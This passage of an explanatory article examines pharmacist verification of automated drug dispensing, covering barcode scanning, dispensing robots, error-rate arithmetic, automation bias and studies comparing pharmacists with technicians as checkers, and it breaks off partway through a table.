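# Pharmacist verification of automated dispensing as a case of people checking machines

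## How a prescription is filled and checked

Pharmacist verification is a licensed pharmacist's check of a prescription, and of the medicine filled from it, before the medicine goes to a patient. For a long time, pharmacists were checking the work of other people, the doctor who wrote the order and the assistant who counted the tablets. Machines now do much of that work. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) dates the first electronic drug cabinets on US hospital wards to the 1980s and barcode scanning at the bedside to the 1990s. Software now warns of dangerous drug combinations while a doctor is typing the order, and in some pharmacies robots pick and pack the doses. The pharmacist's approval has mostly stayed in place, which makes pharmacy one of the better-measured examples of people reviewing machines' work.

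### The path through a hospital

A prescriber, usually a doctor, first enters an order in the hospital's electronic health record, specifying the drug, dose, route, frequency and duration. During entry, software called clinical decision support warns of interactions, allergies, duplicates or unusual doses. Schneider (2018), in *The Impact of Technology on Safe Medicines Use and Pharmacy Practice*, reports that the share of US hospitals with electronic ordering and such warnings rose from 2.5% in 2003 to 95.6% in 2016. The prescriber can respond to a warning by changing the order, or can override the warning and leave the order unchanged.

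In the next step, order verification, the pharmacist reviews whether the prescription is right for the patient. The pharmacist sees the order beside the patient's age, weight, kidney function, allergies and other drugs, along with any software warnings, and either approves it or raises it with the prescriber. In November 2015, CMS, the federal agency that runs the US public insurance programme Medicare, issued guidance telling hospital inspectors to expect this review before the first dose of every order, except in emergencies. According to Schneider, US hospital pharmacists spend more than 40% of their time reviewing and verifying orders.

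In most of Finland, according to Shermock and colleagues, pharmacists review only limited groups of orders, on weekdays, and often after the nurse has given the drug. Before Helsinki University Hospital installed its new record system, some people there discussed whether decision support could replace pharmacists' medication reviews altogether. Reported ordering errors rose after the installation, partly because they had become easier to see, and doctors and nurses asked for order verification at weekends too. American hospitals, meanwhile, have moved somewhat away from pharmacist review. Schneider, Pedersen and colleagues (2024) found in *ASHP National Survey of Pharmacy Practice in Hospital Settings* that 73.4% of responding hospitals used "autoverification", in which the record system approves orders that meet preset criteria without waiting for a pharmacist. This figure is not the share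 of orders approved that way, and only about a fifth of the hospitals surveyed replied.

Nurses used to fill prescriptions on the ward from bulk containers, and early studies that Schneider recounts found errors in up to 10% of the doses patients received. Hospitals replaced this with the unit dose system, in which the pharmacy sends each dose in its own labelled package, with no more than a day's supply at a time. The change cut errors by as much as half, but packing every patient's doses by hand took a great deal of labour, and orders changed faster than the pharmacy could repack. Robots in the central pharmacy solved the labour problem, but cabinets on the ward solved both. In the 2023 survey, 86.1% of hospitals used cabinets as the main way of distributing regular doses, while Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital pharmacies* puts the share relying mainly on a central robot at 2%.

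The pharmacist's role depends on where the order is filled. When a technician or a robot fills it in the central pharmacy, the pharmacist verifies it a second time before the drug leaves for the ward, according to the textbook sequence in Kendall Hunt's *Filling and Delivery of Medication Orders*. In this step, called product verification or the final check, the pharmacist checks that the filled item is the drug, strength and form that the prescriber ordered. With a ward cabinet, the pharmacist's approval of the order unlocks the drug, and a nurse takes it out without a pharmacist seeing that patient's dose. Any check on the product has to happen earlier, when pharmacy staff restock the cabinet. By 2017, about three quarters of US hospitals scanned barcodes during restocking. For a few urgent drugs, such as antidotes, the nurse can open the drawer without waiting for approval.

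At the bedside, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and software compares both with the order. Schneider reports that 92.6% of US hospitals scanned this way in 2016, up from 1.5% in 2002. The scan can stop a nurse from giving a dose meant for another patient, but it does not check whether the ordered dose was sensible. Shermock and colleagues write that bedside scanning "relies on correct orders".

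### The path through a community pharmacy

Outside hospitals, the prescription usually arrives electronically, and a staff member uses the pharmacy's software to match it to a product on the market. This choice matters because every later scan checks against the selected product.

Order verification here also relies on software. For patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, federal rules require a drug review before each prescription is filled or delivered. eCFR's *Prospective drug review*, the text of the rule in the online federal code, lists the problems to screen for: duplicate treatment, a drug that conflicts with the patient's disease, interactions with other drugs, wrong dose, wrong duration, allergy, and signs of misuse. Software can check for some of these with arithmetic. The daily dose is the strength times the quantity, divided by the days of supply,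 so sixty 500 mg tablets for thirty days come to 1,000 mg a day. A program can compare that figure with a preset limit, but the pharmacist has to find out whether a dose above the limit is a mistake or a specialist's deliberate choice.

A technician or a counting machine then fills the prescription. In the United States, this often means counting tablets from a large stock bottle into a small one, while Finnish pharmacies hand over the manufacturer's sealed pack. The American Pharmacists Association's *Targeted medication safety best practices for community pharmacy* includes barcode verification at this stage, in which staff scan the product's barcode and software compares it with the order.

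To verify the product, the pharmacist usually compares the pills in the open bottle with a professional close-up photograph of the correct pill on a screen. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes this comparison and notes that the industry is moving towards checking a photograph of the filled bottle instead of the bottle itself. The pharmacist checks the imprint (the letters and numbers stamped on the pill), colour, shape and score line. Pharmacy Times' *How to verify a prescription part II* describes an error in which the pharmacy filled a bottle correctly labelled as gabapentin 600 mg, a drug for seizures and nerve pain, with gemfibrozil 600 mg, a drug for blood fats.

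In the last step, hand-over, staff confirm the patient's identity, ideally with two identifiers such as name and date of birth. The Medicaid rule also requires the pharmacist to offer advice on the medicine. A patient who hears what a drug is for may notice that it is not the one the doctor discussed.

### Right order, right product

The pharmacist therefore has to judge both whether the order is right for the patient and whether the dispensed drug matches the order. British practice calls the first a clinical check and the second an accuracy check. The flow chart in *Incidence, type and causes of dispensing errors* (James, Barlow and colleagues, 2009) puts the clinical check near the start and the final accuracy check near the end. Passing one does not mean a prescription would pass the other. If a doctor orders ten times the intended dose and nobody catches the mistake, the order can still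 pass every later check for accuracy. The robot picks the quantity ordered, the barcodes match, the pills look like the photograph, and the nurse's scanner confirms the right patient.

Barcode systems have the same limit, though it is less obvious. A scan shows only that two records agree, and both can be wrong. Since 2019 Finnish pharmacists have had to scan every pack, and their software raises an alert if the pack differs from the product selected on the screen. Mäkinen, Holmström and colleagues (2024) point out in *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020* that the alert cannot work if the pharmacist selected the wrong product. Drug Topics' *10 strategies reduce medication errors* describes a shortcut with the same result. Someone pulls the wrong bottle off the shelf and types its code into the order, so later scans compare the wrong bottle with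 its own code.

### What a check leaves behind

A fill error is an item filled with the wrong drug, strength, form or quantity, whether a person or a machine made the mistake. The base rate is how common errors are among the items a checker sees. The detection rate is the share of those errors that the checker catches, and the residual error rate is the share of items that still contain an error afterwards. For product verification the three fit together simply:

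residual error rate = fill error rate × (1 − detection rate)

If a pharmacy fills 10,000 items and gets 1% of them wrong, it makes 100 errors. A pharmacist who catches 90% of those errors lets 10 through, so 0.1% of the items are still wrong after the check.

The same pharmacist will sometimes reject a correct item, which is a false alarm. (The term also covers a software warning when nothing is wrong.) If the pharmacist rejects 1% of the 9,900 correct items, there will be 99 false alarms and 90 real catches, so about half of all rejections will be justified. If the pharmacy then buys a machine that makes a tenth as many fill errors, there will be 10 errors in 10,000 items. The pharmacist will catch 9 of them and still raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one rejection in twelve will be justified, even though the pharmacist is as accurate as before. A low base rate of errors has this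 effect on any checker, human or software, and partly explains why people stop paying attention to warnings.

Errors that one checker misses are often harder for a second checker to catch. If two checkers each catch 90% of 100 errors, the first leaves 10 and the second leaves 1, but only if their failures are independent, meaning that an error the first missed is no harder for the second to catch than any other. If the 10 remaining errors are all look-alike tablets, a second person looking at the same tablets under the same lamp might catch 2 and leave 8. The calculation should therefore use the second checker's detection rate for errors the first has missed, which hardly anyone measures. Finnish pharmacies blamed similar packaging for 26% of the errors they reported and similar names for 21%, which gives reason to expect a low rate, since packaging that fools one person may well fool the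 next.

Hospitals use procedures to try to keep checks independent. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* defines an independent second check as one in which two people verify the item separately, neither knowing the other's result. This keeps one checker from influencing the other, but both can still confuse tablets that look alike. The Service also warns that each person may presume the other will catch a mistake, in which case adding the second check makes the first less likely to detect errors. Pairing a person with a scanner looks more promising, since a scanner doesn't rely on how a package looks and a pharmacist can notice wrong tablets under a correct barcode. But if someone entered the wrong product at the start, both will check the item against that wrong entry.

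### Why people miss errors

The formula uses a fixed detection rate for each checker. Human-factors research, the study of how people perform with machines and in working conditions, gives three reasons to doubt that the rate is fixed.

Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's wrong advice, or of missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea in the 1990s in work on cockpit automation, and they called the first failure an error of commission and the second an error of omission. In a pharmacy, accepting a wrong pill because an image-recognition program approved it is an error of commission. Passing a dangerous dose because no warning appeared is an error of omission, which is probably harder to notice because there was no advice to question. Tsai and colleagues instead define automation bias as a mistaken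 belief that a machine performs consistently, which can also lead people to reject good advice.

The vigilance decrement is the decline in a person's detection of rare signals over a long, repetitive task. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s for the Royal Air Force, which wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved round a dial in equal steps and occasionally jumped a double step. Within about half an hour, they were missing more of the jumps. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Tsai and colleagues list overload (the task drains a person's capacity to process information), underload (monotony lets the mind drift) and fatigue. These explanations call for different remedies, because extra information on the screen might make a bored pharmacist more alert but overwhelm one who is already overloaded.

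People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this rare-target effect in 2005 with a search task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed a far larger share of targets when few images contained one than when half of them did. Observers who seldom find anything give up the search sooner. In the invented pharmacy above, if the better machine makes errors so rare that the pharmacist's detection rate falls from 90% to 70%, 3 errors get through instead of the 1 predicted by the formula. That is still fewer than the original 10. All of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulators, and a pharmacist who could lose their licence may search harder than a volunteer.

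### How researchers count errors

Published error rates in pharmacy differ by factors of hundreds, and much of the difference comes from how people count errors. In direct observation, a researcher watches the work or re-checks items after the pharmacist has approved them. In a planted-error test, the researcher mixes known errors in with correct items and counts how many the checker finds. In voluntary reporting, staff fill in a form when they learn of an error.

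A review by James and colleagues describes a small, five-day comparison of observation with incident reporting at one mail-order pharmacy. Observers found 16 errors in 3,337 prescriptions, while the incident forms for the same prescriptions recorded none. In the review, 88% of the British studies relied on incident forms and two thirds of the American ones used observation, so comparing their error rates without accounting for method would make British pharmacies look far safer. Rates are also hard to compare because the review found 21 definitions of dispensing errors, and only 8 of the 45 papers that gave an error rate clearly explained how they had calculated it.

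The gap is just as wide in recent figures. Finnish pharmacies reported 2,117 errors in 2020 against 67.1 million prescriptions, or about 3 per 100,000. Tsai and colleagues cite an estimate for community pharmacies of 2.4 per 100, more than 700 times as high. Some of that difference may be real, since a sealed pack leaves less room for error than a hand-counted bottle. But the Finnish study excluded errors that staff caught before the medicine left the pharmacy, and roughly a third of the eligible pharmacies sent in no reports in a given year. Reports are more useful for following a trend, if reporting habits stay the same, and for learning about causes, because the person who fills in the form often knows what happened. They cannot be used to calculate the share of errors caught, because errors that nobody noticed are missing from the total and the result will be too high.

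Observation is more accurate, but staff may take more care with a researcher in the room, and the researcher can miss errors too. Planting errors gives the cleanest detection rate because the experimenter knows exactly how many there are to find, but it also makes errors common. In Tsai and colleagues' test, 24 of every 100 items were wrongly filled, ten times the rate they cite for real pharmacies. If the rare-target effect holds for pharmacists, people tested this way will look better at catching errors than they are in ordinary work.

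## Doses checked by eye and then by barcode at a Boston hospital

Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston studied the final check twice, before and after the pharmacy began scanning barcodes. In the earlier study, which Jennifer Cina and colleagues published in 2006, technicians filled doses by hand, pharmacists checked them by eye, and observers then looked for errors the pharmacists had missed. Over seven months, the technicians made errors in 5,075 of the 140,755 doses they filled, or 3.6%, according to *Hospital pharmacy medication dispensing is highly accurate, but still inadequate*, a summary by AHRQ, the US government health research agency that helped fund the work. The pharmacists caught 4,016 of these errors and missed 1,059.

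They therefore caught 79% of the errors (4,016 ÷ 5,075), leaving errors in 0.75% of doses (1,059 ÷ 140,755), or about one in 133. Poon, Cina and colleagues (2006) report in *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events*, the later study of barcodes there, that the pharmacy dispensed about 5.9 million doses a year. At the measured error rate, about 120 wrong doses would have gone to the wards every day. Poon and colleagues cite an estimate that nurses intercept about a third of such errors, which would leave around 80 a day.

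A panel of physicians judged that only 249 of the 1,059 missed errors could have injured a patient, and classed 70 of those as serious and 2 as life-threatening. That is one potentially harmful dose in every 565. The most common of these errors were the wrong drug (36%), the wrong strength (35%) and the wrong form (21%). The panel also counted 26 potentially life-threatening errors in the study, such as an adult strength sent to the intensive care unit for newborns. If that total includes errors the pharmacists caught, as it seems to, they stopped 24 of the 26, or 92%. The numbers are small, but pharmacists may well notice a dangerous mistake more readily than a trivial one.

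The 79% also depends on a broad definition of error, which included wrong tablet counts and missing warning labels. In Poon and colleagues' baseline figures for the same pharmacy, which exclude controlled drugs such as narcotics, 0.88% of doses were still wrong after the pharmacist's check, but only 0.37% were expired or were the wrong drug, strength or form. A pharmacist can pass 19 tablets instead of 20 without misreading a label, so the 79% may understate how well pharmacists recognise a wrong drug.

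People filled all of these doses by hand, including the roughly two thirds meant for automated cabinets on the wards, which technicians picked off shelves. The study therefore measures how well one person checks another's work by eye, and is not a direct guide to how well a pharmacist checks a robot. Technicians made mistakes in 4.2% of the doses for cabinets, a repetitive, high-volume task, and in 6% of those for individual patients' carts, which involved many different and less familiar drugs.

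### Other measurements of the final check

For two weeks in the early 2000s, staff at a London hospital pharmacy recorded every error they found at the final check. They found at least one in 2.1% of 4,849 items. Over a year, errors discovered outside the pharmacy were reported for only 0.02% of 194,584 items. Judging by these two rates, the check misses about 1 error in 100, compared with 1 in 5 in Boston.

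The London figure for missed errors, however, includes only those that somebody noticed and reported. If wrong items had left the London pharmacy at the Boston rate of 0.75%, its detection rate would have been about 74%. The London researchers also interviewed people who had made errors, and identified relying on others to find and correct mistakes as one of the causes. A final check may therefore increase the number of errors that reach it, but neither pharmacy's figures could show this.

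Tests with planted errors show higher detection rates than the Boston hospital's. Pharmacy Times (2003) describes studies in which researchers hid errors in simulated pharmacy orders and medication carts, and an independent second check found 93% to 97% of them. In a simulated pharmacy, people were also much better at finding other people's mistakes than their own, which supports having someone other than the person who filled the order check it.

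Pharmacists did less well in a British test by Hannah Family, a researcher at the University of Bath, who asked community pharmacists and pharmacy students to check 50 filled items, five of which were wrong. Two thirds of the pharmacists and three quarters of the students missed at least one error, Chemist+Druggist reported in 2014. The reports give no detection rate for single errors, but these shares allow a rough estimate. If every error was equally easy to find and every pharmacist equally good, each pharmacist had about an 80% chance of catching each error, because 0.8 to the fifth power is about a third, the share who found all five. The same calculation gives 76% for the students. The true average would be higher if some errors were much harder to find than others, and lower if some pharmacists were much better than others.

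In Family's study, one item in ten was wrong. Family expected the rare-target effect to make ordinary work harder, since only about 3% of items contain errors, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Two thirds of pharmacists miss at least one of five dispensing errors*. In Boston, 3.6% of doses contained errors, and pharmacists still caught about 80% of those errors. This is weak evidence against a large rare-target effect between one error in ten and one in thirty, although the hospital pharmacists had a different job, checking single doses. Neither result covers the much lower error rates that pharmacists see when a machine fills the orders.

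### What a pharmacist's training adds

Comparing a tablet with a label doesn't obviously require a pharmacy degree. Klammer and Ensom (1994), in *Pharmacy Technician Refill Checking*, asked whether licensed pharmacists were better than well-trained technicians at the final check of repackaged drugs. Hospitals had already begun to test this by letting specially trained technicians check what other technicians had filled, which American pharmacists call "tech-check-tech".

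Three large hospitals in Washington State compared pharmacists and trained technicians as checkers in 1991 and 1992. Pharmacists checked the drawers of single doses for three months, technicians checked them for the next three, and investigators re-checked about a third of the doses from each period. *Accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in identifying dispensing errors* (1994) reports that the pharmacists missed 107 errors in 49,718 doses (0.22%) and the technicians missed 50 in 55,470 (0.09%). The abstract gives the pharmacists' error-detection rate as 0.0125%, which would mean that they missed nearly all the errors. This is probably a misprint for 1.25%, in which case the pharmacists caught about 85% of errors and the technicians, by the same reasoning, about 93%.

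Other trials had similar results, but they often reported accuracy instead of the share of errors caught, which is more useful. Ambrose, Saya and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists*, found that pharmacists at two hospitals in the Los Angeles area were 99.52% accurate and technicians 99.89%. Accuracy looks high however well someone checks, because most doses are right to begin with. In the Boston pharmacy, a checker who approved every dose unseen would have been 96.4% accurate and caught no errors. Wilson (2002), in *Review of Tech-Check-Tech*, found ten studies of the practice, but only two gave a detection rate. Technicians averaged 97% and pharmacists 94%.

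The most striking comparison comes from community pharmacies in Wisconsin, where Andreski, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Pharmacy Practice*, reported a residual error rate of 0.16% after pharmacists' checks and 0.01% after technicians'. In numbers, that is about 21 errors in 12,891 prescriptions against about 3 in 27,447. Several features of the trial favoured the technicians:

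- Each technician had to verify 1,000 prescriptions with at least 99.8% accuracy before joining. The pharmacists had no such entrance test.
- Technicians could not verify a prescription if staff had overridden the software while filling it, so some awkward cases stayed with the pharmacists.
- Only pharmacists could audit the technicians' work, while technicians and student interns could also audit the pharmacists'. If technicians really are the better checkers, the pharmacists auditing them probably overlooked more.

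The pharmacies also collected and reported the figures themselves. Andreski and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in seven Iowa pharmacies, which instead found more errors after technicians' checks (0.51% of prescriptions) than after pharmacists' (0.27%), though the difference could easily be due to chance.

These results give little reason to think that a pharmacist's training improves the matching itself. Technicians who check for a living have practice, have recently been tested and perhaps have fewer distractions. The students in Family's study, who had not yet started their careers, did only slightly worse than the pharmacists. James, Davies and Kinchin (2010), in *Understanding vs. competency*, found that both students and pharmacy staff could detect inaccurate items with only a superficial grasp of the dispensing process and what causes errors in it.

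Training could still help a checker notice that an item makes no sense, as with the adult strength bound for the newborns. The Washington figures are a weak test of this. About 32% of the errors that technicians missed were potentially serious, compared with 25% for pharmacists, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Technicians missed fewer errors overall, so they also missed fewer potentially serious ones, about 16 compared with 27.

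The stronger argument for using technicians is that it frees pharmacists for other work. At the one Wisconsin pharmacy that kept complete time records, the share of pharmacists' time spent on dispensing fell from 62% to 14%, and their time on patient care more than doubled. Regulators have since added a machine check. Iowa Administrative Code's *Technician product verification* (2025) lets technicians do the final check in pharmacies that use barcode scanning and forbid technicians to override it.

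### Three ways of scanning

The Boston hospital converted its pharmacy to barcodes in November and December 2003. It built a centre to put a barcode on every pill, vial and ampoule that came without one, and reorganised filling into three processes, each with its own scanning rule. Poon and colleagues compared 115,164 doses from before the change with 253,984 from after. As in Cina's study, a research pharmacist inspected doses that had already passed the usual check. Staff pharmacists continued to check by eye after the change, so the study compares visual checks alone with visual checks plus scanning.

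The researchers focused mainly on "target errors", the mistakes a barcode should prevent: the wrong drug, strength or form, or an expired product. These fell from 0.37% of doses to 0.06%, and potentially harmful target errors fell from 0.17% to 0.04%. These figures are averages, and the results differed greatly between the processes.

| Process | How staff stocked and picked | Scanning when filling | Target errors | Potentially harmful target errors |
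|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-day fill (less common drugs, for named patients) | By hand, from shelves | Every dose | Down 96% | Down 97% |
| Carousel (common, compact drugs for ward cabinets) | Scan on loading; machine directs the technician to the right compartment | One dose per batch | Down 93% | Down 86% |
| Alternate zone (common drugs too bulky for the carousel or needing a refrigerator) | By hand, from shelves | One dose per batch | Down 60% | Up 2.4-fold |

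The paper's abstract counts the carousel among the processes that scanned every dose, and concludes that pharmacies should scan every dose. But according to the methods section, staff scanned one dose per batch when they loaded the carousel and one per batch when they took drugs out. Scanning every dose worked best. Scanning one dose per batch also worked well when a machine controlled where each drug was kept, but failed where people stocked and picked from open shelves.

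In the alternate zone, potentially harmful errors rose from 0.068% of doses to 0.16%. After the conversion, the researchers found 13 life-threatening target errors, all in this zone. These errors involved high-risk intravenous drugs, including heparin, which prevents clotting, and drugs that support the heart and blood pressure.

On average, barcodes did not reduce the kinds of mistakes they weren't meant to catch. Wrong quantities and wrong or missing warning labels affected about 0.51% of doses both before and after the change, and made up nearly nine tenths of the errors that remained. The pharmacists had far fewer wrong drugs to look for but still let through as many of these other mistakes. Some became more common in particular processes. In the alternate zone, staff left off labels warning against giving a certain strength of potassium chloride through an ordinary arm vein, and potentially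 harmful errors outside the barcodes' target rose 13.5-fold.

### How a partial check can let in more harm

Suppose a technician has to fetch ten vials of one drug. If all ten are wrong, scanning any one of them reveals the mistake. If only two are wrong, because they came from the neighbouring bin, scanning one vial at random finds the mistake only one time in five. Scanning one dose per batch is therefore good at catching a technician who went to the wrong place, but it often misses a mixed batch. The carousel's compartments made mixed batches less likely. Nobody scanned drugs when stocking the open shelves, and Poon and colleagues say errors probably came from mixed-up shelves and unscanned doses.

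The results prompted the hospital to look more closely, and its staff found two more ways a wrong dose could pass the barcode check. Some barcodes were hard to scan, and technicians had been using the computer's cut-and-paste function to enter the code without scanning the vial. Technicians who handled several drugs on one trip also sometimes mixed them up after the scan. In both cases the software recorded a correct match for a dose that might be wrong.

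These routes explain how errors got through, but not why dangerous errors became more common than they were before the scanner was introduced. The paper shows that new wrong-drug and wrong-strength errors appeared in the alternate zone, but it doesn't establish the cause. Poon and colleagues mention overreliance on the technology. A technician who has just scanned one vial correctly may look less carefully at the other nine, and a pharmacist may check a batch less carefully if it has passed the scanner. Either would be automation bias, but this is an inference because nobody recorded how carefully people looked. The reorganisation may also have contributed, since technicians were working from new storage areas under new routines.

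The researchers found no expired drugs after the conversion, which probably explains part of how total errors could fall by 60% while harmful ones rose. They had classed expired drugs as target errors but never as potentially harmful. Removing a large group of harmless errors lowers the total even if a smaller group of dangerous ones is growing. A hospital that tracked only the total would have counted the alternate zone as a success.

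The rise is less certain than it would appear from the reported P value of 0.014, because the test treats each dose as a separate event. One wrong trip to the shelf probably put several wrong vials into a batch, so a few bad trips could account for much of the increase. The large reductions elsewhere are harder to dismiss, though they too come from a single hospital, on weekday day shifts, with staff who knew they were being watched. The conversion changed storage and routines as well as scanning, so the reductions can't be attributed to scanning alone. The researchers judged the potential harm of the errors they intercepted and did not measure injuries.

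The hospital later disabled cut-and-paste in the scanning software and limited technicians to one drug order per trip into the alternate zone. It also asked the software supplier to make the program require a scan of every dose. Poon and colleagues believed these changes had made the process more reliable, but they had not yet measured it again.

### Working around the scanner

Technicians elsewhere also found shortcuts. In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, Galt, Fuji and colleagues (2019) report their 2008 survey of every licensed pharmacist practising in Nebraska. About a quarter replied, 535 in all. They gave 249 descriptions of errors that barcode scanning had reduced and 156 of errors that occurred with it. Workarounds and overrides made up 50 of the 156. One pharmacist described staff who scanned one stock bottle but filled the prescription from two, the second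 of which held a different product. Others reported scans done only after the patient had received the drug. These counts of remarks can't show how often any of this happens, but they do show that the Boston problem was not limited to one hospital's software.

People have ordinary reasons for not scanning. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Barcode Patient and Medication Scanning* reports that nurses on a British hospital ward scanned 243 of the 294 doses that researchers watched them give. Most of the rest had no barcode that the system could use. Nurses gave twelve scannable doses without scanning them, and eleven of these were injections of one drug, which they prepared in another room, usually leaving the box with the barcode there. The scanner raised 14 warnings, and only one concerned a real error, tablets selected when the doctor had ordered an injection. Half of the warnings came from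 barcodes that the system could not identify. A nurse or technician who sees enough false warnings has good reason to expect the next one to be false too.

Skipping a barcode scan matters more if the scan has replaced another check. In *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology to ensure safe medication dispensing*, hospital pharmacists told researchers that scanning saved time, for example by replacing a colleague's manual double-check. If a pharmacy has made this change, someone who types in the code instead of scanning it removes the only independent comparison between the product and the order.

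### A locked drawer in Taiwan

A hospital can also use the scan to control which drug staff can pick up. In *Implementation of Medication-Related Technology and Its Impact on Pharmacy Workflow*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed a 2,202-bed hospital in Taiwan from 2017 to 2023. During that time it installed automated cabinets, then barcode scanning for giving drugs to patients, then a "smart dispensing counter". Staff at the counter scan the code on a medication label, a light marks the right drawer, and only that drawer unlocks.

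Reported dispensing errors fell from 0.0063% of medication orders at the start to 0.0038% with the cabinets, 0.0035% with barcodes and 0.0014% with the counter. The small drop at the barcode stage could have been due to chance. That is weak evidence against barcodes in the pharmacy, because Yu and colleagues describe the system as a way to prevent errors when patients receive their drugs, and a bedside scan comes too late to stop a pharmacist from picking the wrong box. The counter acts at the moment of picking, much as Boston's carousel did, and its introduction coincided with a 60% fall in reported errors.

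The Taiwanese rates can't be compared with Boston's. The researchers took their starting figure from the hospital's incident database, and it is about 120 times lower than the share of doses Cina's observers found wrong after the final check. In each period, between 97% and 99% of the entries were classed as circumstances that could have led to an error. Only four of the 3,703 entries over seven years described an error that reached a patient. The fall may well be real, since it was steep and wrong-drug reports fell by 81% over the whole period. But the study had no comparison hospital, so a change in what staff chose to report could have produced some of the fall.

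### Several bottles behind one scan

The Taiwanese counter can unlock the right drawer and still supply the wrong drug if someone has put the wrong drug in that drawer. A robot that counts tablets into bottles has the same weakness, because it stores each drug in its own compartment and dispenses whatever is there. When a compartment runs low, staff refill it from stock bottles and scan a barcode to confirm the drug. Most robots require a scan of only one bottle, according to *Safeguarding the filling process using automated dispensing technology* (2024), published by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US organisation that works to prevent medication errors. If a refill takes five bottles, a worker can scan the first and pour in the other four unscanned.

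In one pharmacy, a worker refilling a cell with trazodone, an antidepressant, took two 500-tablet bottles from the shelf without noticing that one held topiramate, an epilepsy drug. The same company made both, and the bottles and tablets looked nearly identical. A pharmacist checking a trazodone prescription saw what seemed to be two different drugs in the vial and caught the mistake before any patient received the wrong tablets.

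At another pharmacy, someone poured bottles of the antidepressant paroxetine into a cell of promethazine, an antihistamine. Nobody discovered the mistake for about a month, and the pharmacy had to contact every patient who might have received the wrong drug. Incorrect loading seems to be a common problem. In the Nebraska survey, it accounted for 71 of the 178 descriptions of errors with automated dispensing machines, more than any other cause.

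The two incidents can't be used to estimate a detection rate, but they show how the pharmacist's task changes when a machine does the filling. A technician who picks the wrong bottle by hand usually gets one prescription wrong, whereas a badly loaded cell can affect every prescription the robot fills from it until somebody notices. The pharmacist then has many chances to catch the mistake, but many patients may receive the wrong tablets first. The Institute recommends scanning every stock bottle before pouring it in, which would stop the error before the robot could repeat it. Without that scan, a pharmacy that checks only a sample of its robot's output, as some rules allow, would learn of the mistake only if the sample included an affected vial and the checker noticed the wrong tablets.

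## Dispensing robots and the rules that replace full checking with samples

A pharmacist who checks every dose from an accurate robot spends nearly all of that time looking at correct doses. Several American states have therefore let pharmacies check only a sample of the robot's output, or check what goes into the machine, instead of checking every finished dose. How safe this is depends on how often the robots make errors and whether the errors come one at a time or in batches.

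### How the robots work

A hospital robot handles single doses in barcoded packages. Manufacturers supply some drugs this way, and pharmacy staff pack the rest from bulk stock. The robot scans each package on the way in and records its position. Once a pharmacist has approved an order, the robot fetches the packages, scans them again and bags them. The Ohio Star describes one such robot, the 30-foot-long XR2 from the American company Omnicell, which puts packages in any free space, tracks their expiry dates, and seals and labels the bags. Other machines automate fewer steps. *Automated dispensing systems* describes robotic arms that carry packs from the shelf to a delivery station, where pharmacy staff check and label them.

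A vial-filling robot, which is more common in community pharmacies, counts loose tablets from a cell into a vial and labels it. In Ohio, photographs used for the pharmacist's final check must be in colour, have at least 300 pixels per inch, and show the label, the full quantity and any markings on the pills, according to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *For Stakeholder Comment* (2026), a package of proposed rules that leaves this part largely unchanged. The pharmacist still checks every item but doesn't have to handle the bottle.

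Both kinds of robot select a drug by its code or its position, so most of the errors that remain begin with the people who prepare the machine's work:

- **Packaging.** If someone seals the wrong tablets under a barcode, the robot will match the code correctly and deliver the wrong drug, perhaps hundreds of times.
- **Stocking.** Loose tablets carry no barcode, so a vial robot will go on dispensing from a wrongly filled cell until somebody notices, which took a month in the paroxetine case. A hospital robot that scans every package is much better protected.
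- **Data entry.** The robot fills the order as it stands in the computer. A hospital robot in San Francisco packed a 38-fold overdose this way in 2013. Someone can also link a new barcode to the wrong drug.

Machines have faults of their own as well, such as miscounting tablets or dropping packages.

People stock both dispensing robots and ward cabinets, and in cabinets, at least, stocking errors are common enough to matter. *Effects of a direct refill program for automated dispensing cabinets* reports an inspection of 26 ward cabinets at a 386-bed teaching hospital, in which 62 of 6,829 refilled pockets (0.91%) held the wrong drug, strength or form. After the hospital switched to prepackaged deliveries and barcode-assisted refilling, the figure was 8 of 3,855 (0.21%).

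### Measured error rates

Lin, Gamble and colleagues, in *Evaluating the impact of an automated drug retrieval cabinet* (2024), followed a large hospital pharmacy from August 2021 to October 2022. At first, staff picked urgent doses and cabinet stock from shelves by hand, while an older robot filled the patients' carts. The pharmacy then added a carousel, and later replaced the older robot with an XR2, which handled nearly 71% of the work. The researchers counted filling errors that staff caught before the drugs left the pharmacy. The overall error rate stayed at 0.5% after the pharmacy added the carousel and fell to 0.41% with the XR2, and the rate was zero for orders that the XR2 filled.

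That zero may come from a fairly small number of orders. In the last phase, staff filled 864 orders from the shelves and 348 from the carousel. If these made up the other 29% of the work, the XR2 filled about 3,000 orders. By the usual 95% standard, finding no errors in 3,000 orders is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1 in 1,000.

The overall error rate also fell surprisingly little, by less than a fifth, even though an apparently faultless machine was doing most of the work. If the 0.41% covers all orders, people must have made errors in about 1.4% of the orders left to them. This may be partly because the XR2 replaced another robot, which probably made few errors too. Robots also handle the drugs that come in standard packages and leave people with the awkward ones. A pharmacy that relaxes its checks on the robot therefore has good reason to keep checking what people pick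 by hand.

*Evaluating the safety and efficiency of robotic dispensing systems* (Takase, Masumoto and colleagues, 2022) counted both the errors that pharmacists caught and some of those they missed. It compared the six months before a 768-bed hospital in Kobe, Japan, installed its robots with two three-month periods afterwards. The main machine moves the right storage bin to a slot, a person takes out the number of packs shown on a screen, and a camera or a scale confirms the quantity. A second robot weighs and packs powders, and staff use handheld barcode scanners for most other drugs. A second pharmacist checked everything both before and after the change.

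| | Before the robots | Last three months |
|---|---|---|
| Medication orders | 158,548 | 114,111 |
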